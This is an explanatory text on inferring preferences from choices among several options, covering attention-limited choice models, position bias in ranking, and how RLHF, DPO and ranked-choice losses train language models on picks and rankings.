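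P(x | A) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ w(y) + α if x is the best option in A,

and the same without the final α if it isn't.

In Masatlioglu and Vu's example, one person ranks four options x, y, z, t from best to worst and thinks carefully 20% of the time. The rest of the time, this person chooses on impulse, with a weight of 1 on x and 3 on each of the others. A second person also thinks carefully 20% of the time, but ranks the options y, z, t, x and gives them all equal weight on impulse. When offered any two of the options, both people choose each option with the same probability.

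| Menu | First person (x is best) | Second person (x is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| x and any other option | x 40% | x 40% |
| y and z, y and t, or z and t | first-named 60% | first-named 60% |
| x, y, z | 31%, 34%, 34% | 27%, 47%, 27% |
| x, y, z, t | 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% |

The first person picks x less often than any other option on every menu of two or three, but more often than any other option when all four are available. Someone who judged the options by how often this person picked them from the smaller menus would conclude that x, the best option, was the worst.

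Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three together determine α, the ranking and the relative weights. This works because adding a third option always improves the best option's odds against the others. When z joins x and y, the odds of x over y rise from 2:3 to 11:12 for the first person and fall from 2:3 to 4:7 for the second. A researcher who knows these parameters can predict picks from any larger menu.

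The model also fitted data from an experiment in which 88 people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. It explained the six observed shares slightly better than a probit model with correlated noise (adjusted R² of 0.95 versus 0.89), using four parameters instead of eight. But every menu was a pair, so Masatlioglu and Vu had to assume that earlier payments ranked higher, and the good fit doesn't test their method of finding the ranking. The basic model can't produce the attraction effect because it is a random utility model, but an extension in which some options may be unavailable or go unnoticed can.

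Menus of two and three also determine all the pushes in the context-dependent model, but the accuracy of its predictions for larger menus depends on the assumption that pushes add up. A simple compromise effect can violate this assumption. Suppose laptops 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie in a row from the fastest to the one with the longest battery life. Buyers split evenly on every pair, and the middle laptop on any menu of three has the same advantage over the other two. Even splits mean that any two laptops push each other equally. Fitting the menus {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} requires the push between 1 and 3 to equal the push between 1 and 4, but fitting {1, 3, 4} requires those two pushes to differ by the middle laptop's advantage. The model therefore cannot represent an advantage that is always the same, although it can represent one that grows with the distance between laptops.

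A researcher who had offered every menu of three would notice the poor fit. To detect an effect that appears only when four options are present, they would also have to offer menus of four. Twenty laptops form 4,845 menus of four, compared with 1,140 menus of three.

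## When the learner does not know which options were considered

Suppose a buyer reads about only two laptops, b and d, and chooses b. A shop that assumes the buyer also considered laptop a will conclude that the buyer prefers b to a, although the buyer never compared them. Not choosing an option shows that a person preferred something else on the menu only if the person noticed the option and could have chosen it. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person actually weighs.

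The error can be large. Suppose buyers pick by the multinomial logit model, with weights of 6, 3 and 1 for laptops a, b and d. Of 1,000 buyers, 200 notice all three and 800 notice only b and d.

| | Pick a | Pick b | Pick d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 buyers who notice all three | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| 800 buyers who notice only b and d | 0 | 600 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 660 | 220 |

If the shop assumes that every buyer considered all three options, it will estimate the odds of b over a at 5.5 to 1, when the true odds are 1 to 2. More sales records won't correct this error. The estimated odds of b over d will still be correct, at 3 to 1, because every buyer noticed both.

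If the shop had shown each buyer a and b side by side, hardly anyone would have missed either. Buyers are more likely to miss options in a long list. *Insurance Choice with Non-Monetary Plan Attributes* estimates that in Medicare Part D, the US programme of prescription drug insurance, over 90% of people consider no more than five of the 46 plans on offer.

### Revealed attention

Even without knowing the consideration set, a researcher can sometimes work out what a person prefers. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study someone who always picks the best option they notice. Write Γ(A) for the options the person notices on menu A. Without some restriction on Γ, any picks fit any preference, because the person may have noticed only what they picked. The theory therefore imposes a condition:

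if x is in A but not in Γ(A), then Γ(A \ {x}) = Γ(A).

One assumption is that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. This is true of someone who reads only the first page of search results, since removing a result from the second page leaves the first as it was. It may be false for a crowded shelf, where removing any product can make the others easier to spot.

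Suppose a person picks x from a menu, but picks something else once y is removed. They must have noticed y, because otherwise they would have noticed the same options after its removal and picked x again. Since they still took x when y was available, they prefer x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these inferences, extended by transitivity, are all that can be learned about the preference from the picks. The picks fit the theory exactly when the inferences contain no cycle.

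In one of their examples, a supermarket customer ranks four products t, x, z, y from best to worst but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The supermarket puts y and z there whenever it has them, never puts x and y in the same aisle, and adds t only if there is still room.

| In stock | First aisle | Customer picks |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
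| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

When y sells out, the customer switches from z to x, so they prefer z to y. When z sells out too, they switch from x to t, so they prefer x to z. They therefore prefer x to y, although they never take x when y is in stock, and someone who saw only their choice from {x, y} would conclude the opposite.

Under this condition, a researcher can't infer preferences from picks from pairs alone. Removing the rejected option from a pair leaves only one option, so the pick can't change. A researcher also can't learn anything from a person whose picks from every menu follow a single ranking, because that person may have considered everything or may have noticed only the option they took each time. To learn from pairs, a researcher has to know that people saw both options, which is easy to arrange in a survey.

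Limited attention can also produce the attraction effect without any change in preference. A customer might notice an elegant pen only when a worse one lies beside it.

### Demonstrations and corrections as choices

Sometimes nobody offers a menu at all. A person who shows a robot how to cross a room, or pushes its arm aside, chooses among many possible actions that nobody has listed. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat such behaviour as a pick from a menu, which may be explicit or implicit. The person approximately maximises a reward r, which scores the robot's behaviour. The chance that they pick c from menu A is

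P(c | A) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every c′ in A. The function ψ translates each of the person's options into the robot behaviour it stands for, and a higher β means that the person picks high rewards more reliably. This is the multinomial logit model with a utility of β times the reward.

| Feedback | Menu | Robot behaviour that the pick stands for |
|---|---|---|
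| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The chosen one |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The one demonstrated |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |

The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice a person makes. What it learns depends on which options it assumes the person considered. Suppose someone tells the robot not to go into the water. The robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can infer that the person probably wants something else only if it assumes "stand still" was one of the instructions the person considered.

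Large implicit menus can make feedback very informative. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative when the robot was very uncertain about the reward, while comparisons were better for later refinements. They also warn that an implicit menu is risky because nobody observes it and the robot may assume the wrong one.

### Learners that assume the wrong menu

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this risk. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

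Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. The person demonstrated the best route on their own menu. The robot assumed a different menu when it inferred how much the person cared about avoiding lava and saving time. The researchers left out cases where the person's route wasn't on the assumed menu, because the robot could then detect that something was wrong. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct menu. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

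There were five kinds of error, with 24 cases of each. The table illustrates them with a buyer who ranks laptops a, b and d in that order, from best to worst.

| Error | Buyer considered | Learner assumed | Average regret in the grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu too small, best option on both | a, b, d | a, b | 0.04 |
| Menu too large, best option on both | a, b | a, b, d | −0.04 |
| Menus overlap, best option on both | a, b | a, d | −0.001 |
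| Menu too large, person missed the best option | b, d | a, b, d | 0.23 |
| Menus overlap, person missed the best option | b, d | a, b | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually behaved just as well with the wrong menu. But the last kind of error occasionally made it behave much worse. One of the 24 cases had a regret of 24.7, half the total, so the average of 2.06 is a very rough estimate.

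In the last row, the buyer took laptop b because it was better than d, but the learner doesn't know that d was on the menu and infers that b beat a. Since b is the worst option on the assumed menu, the learner draws only false conclusions. In the row above, it at least learns correctly that b beats d. On one grid, the person chose the better of two poor routes. But all the other routes on the robot's assumed menu were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

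The first two averages cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. If the person would pick the same option from either of two menus, swapping the true menu and the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Regret can still be high in individual cases, and here its standard deviation was about 0.5.

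Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large menu. This protects against leaving out poor options that the person rejected, but it doesn't help when the person overlooked a good one. The robot in the peanut example goes wrong because its assumed menu is too large. The same error occurs in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and the regret was 0.67. A shop whose customers overlook products is safer comparing only the products it knows they noticed. In the example with 1,000 buyers, this gives the correct odds of b over d and no estimate for a.

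### How much position matters

Websites can measure how often people overlook options by randomising the order of a list. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) analyses searches on the travel site Expedia, which randomised the order of hotels in about 30% of them. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.10 points. The average chances were 4.4% and 0.27%, so both increases were about 40% of the average. A learner that ignored position would wrongly attribute the extra clicks and bookings to the hotel's quality.

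*The Power of Rankings*, which uses the same experiment, finds that position affects which hotels people click on but not which of the clicked hotels they book. This suggests that a high position mainly attracts attention and doesn't make a hotel more appealing.

These conclusions depend on the options being shown in random order. On a platform for short-term jobs, users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the job in position 16 as a favourite than the one in position 1. But *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) cautions that the platform hadn't randomised the order, so the jobs at the top may have been better.

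A common model of clicks multiplies the chance that a person sees an option by the chance that they find it relevant. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) sets the chance of seeing position k to 1/k in its simulations. Suppose 20% of people would find the laptop in position 1 relevant, and 60% would find the one in position 4 relevant. The laptop in position 1 gets clicks from 20% of people, while the better match in position 4 gets clicks from only 15%, because only a quarter of people see it. The model also implies that good options gain more clicks from a higher position than poor ones do, as Greminger found for hotels.

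### What each remedy requires

The simplest remedy is to record which options appeared on the screen and in what order. The learner can then exclude options the person never had a chance to see, though the person may still have overlooked some of the others. Researchers can also ask people what they considered, but people may not remember accurately. There is less doubt about which options people considered when the menu is short and shown all at once.

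If a website knows how likely people are to see each position, it can correct its click counts. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) does this by weighting each click by one over the chance that the person examined the result. In the example, a click in position 4 counts four times, which turns 15% back into 60%. However, a few stray clicks far down the list can have a large influence.

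*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes an experiment that finds the weights by randomly swapping the first result with a lower one. If the same laptop gets clicks from 60% of people in position 1 and 15% in position 4, people see position 4 a quarter as often as position 1. The website's operator has to control the order and be willing to show some users a worse list.

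These corrections have had mixed results in practice. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, where position clearly affected clicks. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but didn't consistently produce rankings that agreed better with expert judgements of relevance. They may still have uncovered what users prefer, since experts and users may want different things.

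Another approach is to treat everything a person has picked before as their consideration set. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, tested this by simulating 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options, then estimating how much they valued one feature relative to another.

| Assumed menu | Error, features fixed | Error, features vary |
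|---|---|---|
| All 100 options | 32% | 32% |
| The 10 options considered | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Current pick and 5 earlier picks | 4.6% | −13% |
| Current pick and 40 earlier picks | 0.8% | −1.0% |

The method requires the person's tastes, the options' features and the consideration set to stay the same across occasions. It also underestimates how strongly people care about the features when there are few earlier picks. With five earlier picks and fixed features, it estimated one weight at 0.185 when the true value was 0.5. The reason is clearest when someone has made only two picks, because if they differ, either option is equally likely to have come second, however much the person prefers one of them.

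Researchers can also model attention directly. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), start from a symmetry that holds in standard models when people consider every option. Raising the price of product x by a dollar increases sales of y by the same amount as raising the price of y by a dollar increases sales of x. The symmetry can fail if prices also affect attention. For example, people who look at other insurance plans only when their own becomes expensive will respond to a price rise in their own plan but not to price cuts in other plans. They use the size of such differences to estimate how often people consider each option. In a laboratory test where people chose from known subsets of ten goods, the method accurately estimated how often each good had been available.

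The method needs price changes and strong assumptions about preferences. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that the symmetry can fail even when everyone considers every option, if people's choices depend on their income. The symmetry can also hold when people overlook options, as long as prices don't affect which ones they overlook.

Other models rely on changes in the menu rather than in prices. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* uses varied menus that always include a default option, which takes no effort to consider. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) allows preferences to differ between people and needs data from only some of the possible menus, but it restricts how attention can change between menus.

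For some purposes it doesn't matter why people ignore an option. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that a researcher who knows how demand responds to prices and incomes can calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change, without knowing which options they considered. This requires that consideration sets stay the same when prices change, so that an option a person always overlooks has the same effect on their choices as one they like too little to buy at any relevant price. But a shop deciding whether to put laptop a in its window needs to know the difference, because the display would win over buyers who had overlooked a but not those who had seen it and preferred b.

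## Training language models on choices among several responses

A developer of language models, unlike a shop, chooses the options people see and knows exactly what they were. The options are written responses to the same prompt, usually from the model in training. The developer also decides how many responses to show and whether to ask people to pick one, rank them or compare two.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

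The standard method first trains a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. If a person prefers response w to response l, the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine the two steps. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and β the strength of the penalty.

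1. For any reward r, the language model that best balances reward against the penalty writes y with probability P(y) = P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Rearranging gives r(y) = s(y) + β log Z, where s(y) = β log(P(y)/P₀(y)).
3. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The loss becomes −log σ(s(w) − s(l)), which depends only on the language model.

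Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response, so the cancellation makes the method practical. Z also cancels for larger menus under the multinomial logit and Plackett–Luce models, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves their probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for rankings, so the method isn't limited to pairs.

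Halpern and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that reward models are typically trained on comparisons of two responses, and that developers often convert rankings into pairs.

### Rankings split into pairs

The best-known example of this conversion is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which was faster than comparing them two at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The training data covered 33,000 prompts.

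OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model then overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. A response from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network could train on it eight times in one pass through the data. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computing time, because the network scored each response only once.

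Averaging has another effect, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: prompts with more responses no longer dominate the loss. But it may go too far. If people follow the Plackett–Luce model and the responses are about equally good, the most precise estimate gives a pair from a ranking of nine half the weight of a pair from a ranking of four. Averaging gives it one sixth. (This calculation ignores overfitting, which was the researchers' main concern.)

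Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting a ranking into all its pairs with using the likelihood of the full ranking. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights, but with enough data the full likelihood gives more precise estimates.

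In their simulations with up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood gave smaller errors, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than of four. The Fisher information showed that the difference is modest, at least for equally good responses.

Another of their results applies to both methods and may matter more. They construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward performs badly on average, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because the estimated rewards of responses that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty fixes the problem, but asking for rankings instead of pairwise comparisons doesn't.

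### When similar responses divide the picks

Larger menus can also distort a reward model when several responses have much the same content. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), responses x₁ and x₂ are equally good versions of an answer that 60% of people want, and y is a different answer that the other 40% want.

| Menu | Pick x₁ | Pick x₂ | Pick y |
|---|---|---|---|
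| x₁ and y | 60% | – | 40% |
| x₁, x₂ and y | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A reward model trained on the pair gives x₁ a reward that is log(3/2) = 0.41 higher than y's. One trained on picks from all three gives y a reward that is log(4/3) = 0.29 higher than x₁'s, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This is the red bus and blue bus problem again, but instead of getting a transport forecast wrong, the developer trains a language model to write the answer that most people don't want, which is worse.

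The failure can occur even when the responses vary from menu to menu. Suppose the original model writes the popular kind of answer 80% of the time, and the developer draws four responses at random for each menu. On menus that include both kinds, 66% of the responses are popular on average, but only 60% of people pick one. Each popular response is therefore picked less often than its share of the menu, and the reward model scores it lower than unpopular ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, reward modelling and DPO then both produce a model that almost always writes the unpopular kind. In a mixed pair, exactly half the responses are popular, so training follows the majority's preference. With larger menus, the failure is more likely if the original model writes popular answers more often.

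The researchers also tested this with real text. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the judges, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. They trained one reward model on menus with one response from each system, and another on menus with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The first model predicted the preferred response in about 70% of new pairs, and the second in less than half, which is worse than guessing.

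This experiment used one prompt, simulated judges and deliberately lopsided menus. If every menu had contained two responses of each kind, each informative response would have received about 35% of the picks and each concise one about 15%, and the reward model should have ranked them correctly. But lopsided menus are likely in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues note, a language model tends to express the same few answers in many slightly different ways.

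Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting answers from larger menus into pairs might help. Whether it does depends on whether people were asked to pick one response or rank them all. Suppose 100 people each pick one response from x₁, x₂ and y. After splitting, y has 40 wins and 30 losses against x₁, so the odds are still wrong. If the 100 people instead rank all three, 60 of them put x₁ above y, and using every pair gives the correct odds of 3 to 2. The Plackett–Luce likelihood is more efficient than using pairs when its assumptions hold. They don't hold here, so although it also puts x₁ first, it gives odds of 2 to 1.

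Some training methods have trouble with similar responses even when people compare only two responses at a time. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the variety of people's preferences and treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. Suppose there are two kinds of response, with ten ways to write the first and 100 ways to write the second, and 60% of people prefer any response of the first kind to any of the second. The model learns to make each response of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each of the second, so the first kind appears only 15/(15 + 100) ≈ 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to write them.

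Ordinary reward models trained on pairs can also be sensitive to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, with no restriction on the rewards, ranks responses by how often each would be preferred to another drawn at random. This is the Borda rule from voting theory.

Suppose 55% of people prefer response x to response y. If these are the only two responses, x gets the higher reward. The developer then adds z, a slightly clumsier version of y. The same 55% prefer x to z, and 70% of people prefer y to z. If the developer compares every pair equally often, x wins 55% of its comparisons and y wins 57.5% (the average of 45% and 70%), so y now gets the higher reward. This looks like an attraction effect, but nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

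### Ranked-choice optimisation

Tang and Feng propose training language models directly on picks and rankings from sets of more than two responses. Their method extends DPO to any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the responses' rewards, if the likelihood is practical to compute. They try two such models.

The first is multinomial logit. If someone picks w from menu A, the loss is

−log [exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(y))],

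where the sum covers every y in A. If the person instead lists their top k responses in order, the method adds up this loss for each place on the list, removing responses from the menu as the person picks them. With two responses, it is the same as DPO.

The second model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the options. It assumes a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1 that determines how much picks vary. On a menu of n options, the chance of picking an option that has j better ones on the menu is

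φʲ / (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹).

If φ is 0.5, people pick the best of three options 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. They pick the better option from any pair 67% of the time, no matter how much better it is. This model violates IIA because the odds of picking the best option over the worst are 2 to 1 when only those two are offered, but 4 to 1 when an option ranked between them is added.

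For a single pick w, the logarithm of this formula gives a loss equal to log(1/φ) times the number of rejected responses that score higher than w, plus a constant. Counts change in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle, so Tang and Feng replace the count with a smooth approximation:

log(1/φ) × Σ σ(s(y) − s(w)),

where the sum covers the rejected responses. For a list y₁, …, y_k from a menu of n, the loss is

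log(1/φ) × [Σᵢ (n − i) σ(s(yᵢ₊₁) − s(yᵢ)) + Σ σ(s(y) − s(y_k))].

The first sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1, and the second covers the responses that aren't on the list. With a list of two from a menu of five, the loss compares the first response with the second, with a weight of 4, and the second with each of the other three. φ is estimated separately for each prompt from how predictable the text of the responses is to the language model. More predictable responses give a smaller φ and a larger weight.

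The rank-based loss also treats serious errors differently than DPO does. Suppose the model scores a rejected response 5 points above the chosen one. DPO pushes the scores towards the right order almost as hard as it can, while the rank-based loss hardly pushes them because σ is nearly flat at 5. This limits the damage from wrong labels but leaves some real mistakes uncorrected.

Neither model solves the problem of similar responses. If choices among x₁, x₂ and y split 30–30–40, the best-fitting central ranking puts y first, as multinomial logit does.

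### How much the larger menus helped

Tang and Feng used no human judgements in their experiments. For each of about 64,000 prompts, the original language model wrote five responses and a reward model ranked them. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst of the five. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged the trained models' answers on two standard tests. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4.

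The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. SimPO is a pairwise method that adjusts the reward for response length. The length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in length between the answers the judge compared.

| Method | Training data from each prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.40% | 24.76% | 23.6% |
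| DPO | Best and worst | 40.24% | 41.24% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | Best and worst | 38.84% | 44.15% | 33.5% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.47% | 33.02% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Best of five | 48.08% | 41.33% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Top two of five | 47.69% | 40.12% | 35.8% |
| Rank-based | Top two of five | 53.01% | 41.95% | 37.2% |

The best ranked-choice method beat DPO by almost 13 percentage points on the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate. After controlling for length, it was less than one point ahead of DPO and more than two points behind SimPO. Most of its gain over DPO on this test therefore seems to have come from longer answers.

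Splitting the top-two lists into pairs gave the worst results of any method in the table and took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for training on the lists directly. Under the Plackett–Luce model, splitting should lose only a little precision, so something else must explain the poor results. Overfitting of the kind OpenAI's researchers saw is a plausible explanation, since the same responses appear in several pairs.

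A second comparison varied the size of the menu and the length of the list, always with the rank-based model.

| Responses on the menu | Answer | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best | 48.71% | 39.33% | 36.5% |
| 3 | Best | 50.49% | 40.28% | 36.3% |
| 3 | Top two | 49.65% | 39.57% | 36.9% |
| 5 | Best | 51.17% | 39.19% | 36.3% |
| 5 | Top two | 53.01% | 41.95% | 37.2% |
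| 5 | Top three | 52.59% | 41.05% | 37.7% |
| 5 | Top four | 51.08% | 39.92% | 37.4% |

The method in the first row trains on the same pairs as DPO, and its win rate is 8.5 points higher. Changing the loss therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, and larger menus account for the other 4.3 points. On menus of the same size, the ordinary win rates for different list lengths differ by at most 1.9 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Tang and Feng suggest that longer lists may add noise because the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge.

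The advantage also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, the rank-based method with top-two lists scored 25.8%, DPO 25.9% and SimPO 27.2%. The rank-based loss on ordinary pairs scored highest, at 27.4%.

Results with two other small models were mixed as well. On Gemma-2-9B, the top-two method had a higher ordinary win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (55.6% against 58.0%). On Mistral-7B, it beat both DPO and SimPO on both AlpacaEval 2 measures but scored lower than SimPO on Arena-Hard.

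Using a reward model to produce the rankings avoids many of the difficulties that larger menus raise. The model gives each response one score, whatever else is on the menu, so its pairwise preferences determine its choices from larger menus. Similar responses can't split its picks, and ranking five responses takes little more effort than comparing two. The experiments show that a language model can learn from such rankings, but not whether people's picks and rankings would work as well.

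### Training with ties

Sometimes neither of two responses is better. UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied Tang and Feng's prompts, also contains quality scores from GPT-4. In one example, two descriptions of the career of Ninette de Valois, who founded the Royal Ballet, both scored 8.5, yet a widely used version of the dataset labels one of them as preferred. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend DPO so that it can learn from ties. They adapt a model of paired comparisons that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If the first response's reward exceeds the second's by m, then

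- the chance that the first wins is σ(m − α);
- the chance that the second wins is σ(−m − α);
- the rest is the chance of a tie.

A larger α makes ties more common. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. If one is ahead by 2, they tie 11% of the time.

The loss is the negative log probability of the observed answer. When two responses tie, training moves their rewards closer together, or leaves them unchanged if they are already equal. DPO would still raise the reward of the response that happened to be labeled "preferred" and lower the other's.

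Guo and colleagues trained two small language models on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. Their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, both on new pairs from UltraFeedback and on a separate test, RewardBench. It also outperformed DPO when the training data had no ties, so part of the benefit must come from something other than learning from ties. One possible source is α, which acts as a margin by which the preferred response has to lead.

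The method can learn from ties even though it cannot predict them. Even between equal responses, a tie would be the most likely outcome only if α exceeded log 2, or about 0.69. This did no harm on the UltraFeedback test pairs, because none were tied.

The ties in these experiments are also ambiguous, because GPT-4's quality score combines ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well a response expresses its confidence. Two responses with the same score may be equally good in every way, or one may be more helpful and the other more honest. Guo and colleagues' model treats both cases as indifference, although the small-improvement test could help tell them apart.

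### Training without a single score

Another approach optimises the language model directly against people's pairwise preferences, without reducing them to a reward. Halpern and colleagues describe one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model whose responses people prefer to any other model's at least half the time.

In the example with near-copies, 55% of people prefer x to y and 55% prefer x to z, so the solution is to write x every time. Adding z, the clumsier copy of y, does not change this. The method also handles cycles. If people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each by two to one, the solution is to write each response a third of the time. A reward model would give all three the same score, so reinforcement learning would leave the original model's mixture unchanged, even if that model wrote x 80% of the time.

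But Nash learning can't detect the problem of the compromise laptop. Suppose half of a model's users want working code and half want an explanation. One response gives the code, another gives the explanation, and a third gives a mediocre version of both. Every comparison between two of these responses splits 50–50, so a model that always writes the compromise is optimal under Nash learning, although nobody would pick the compromise from all three.
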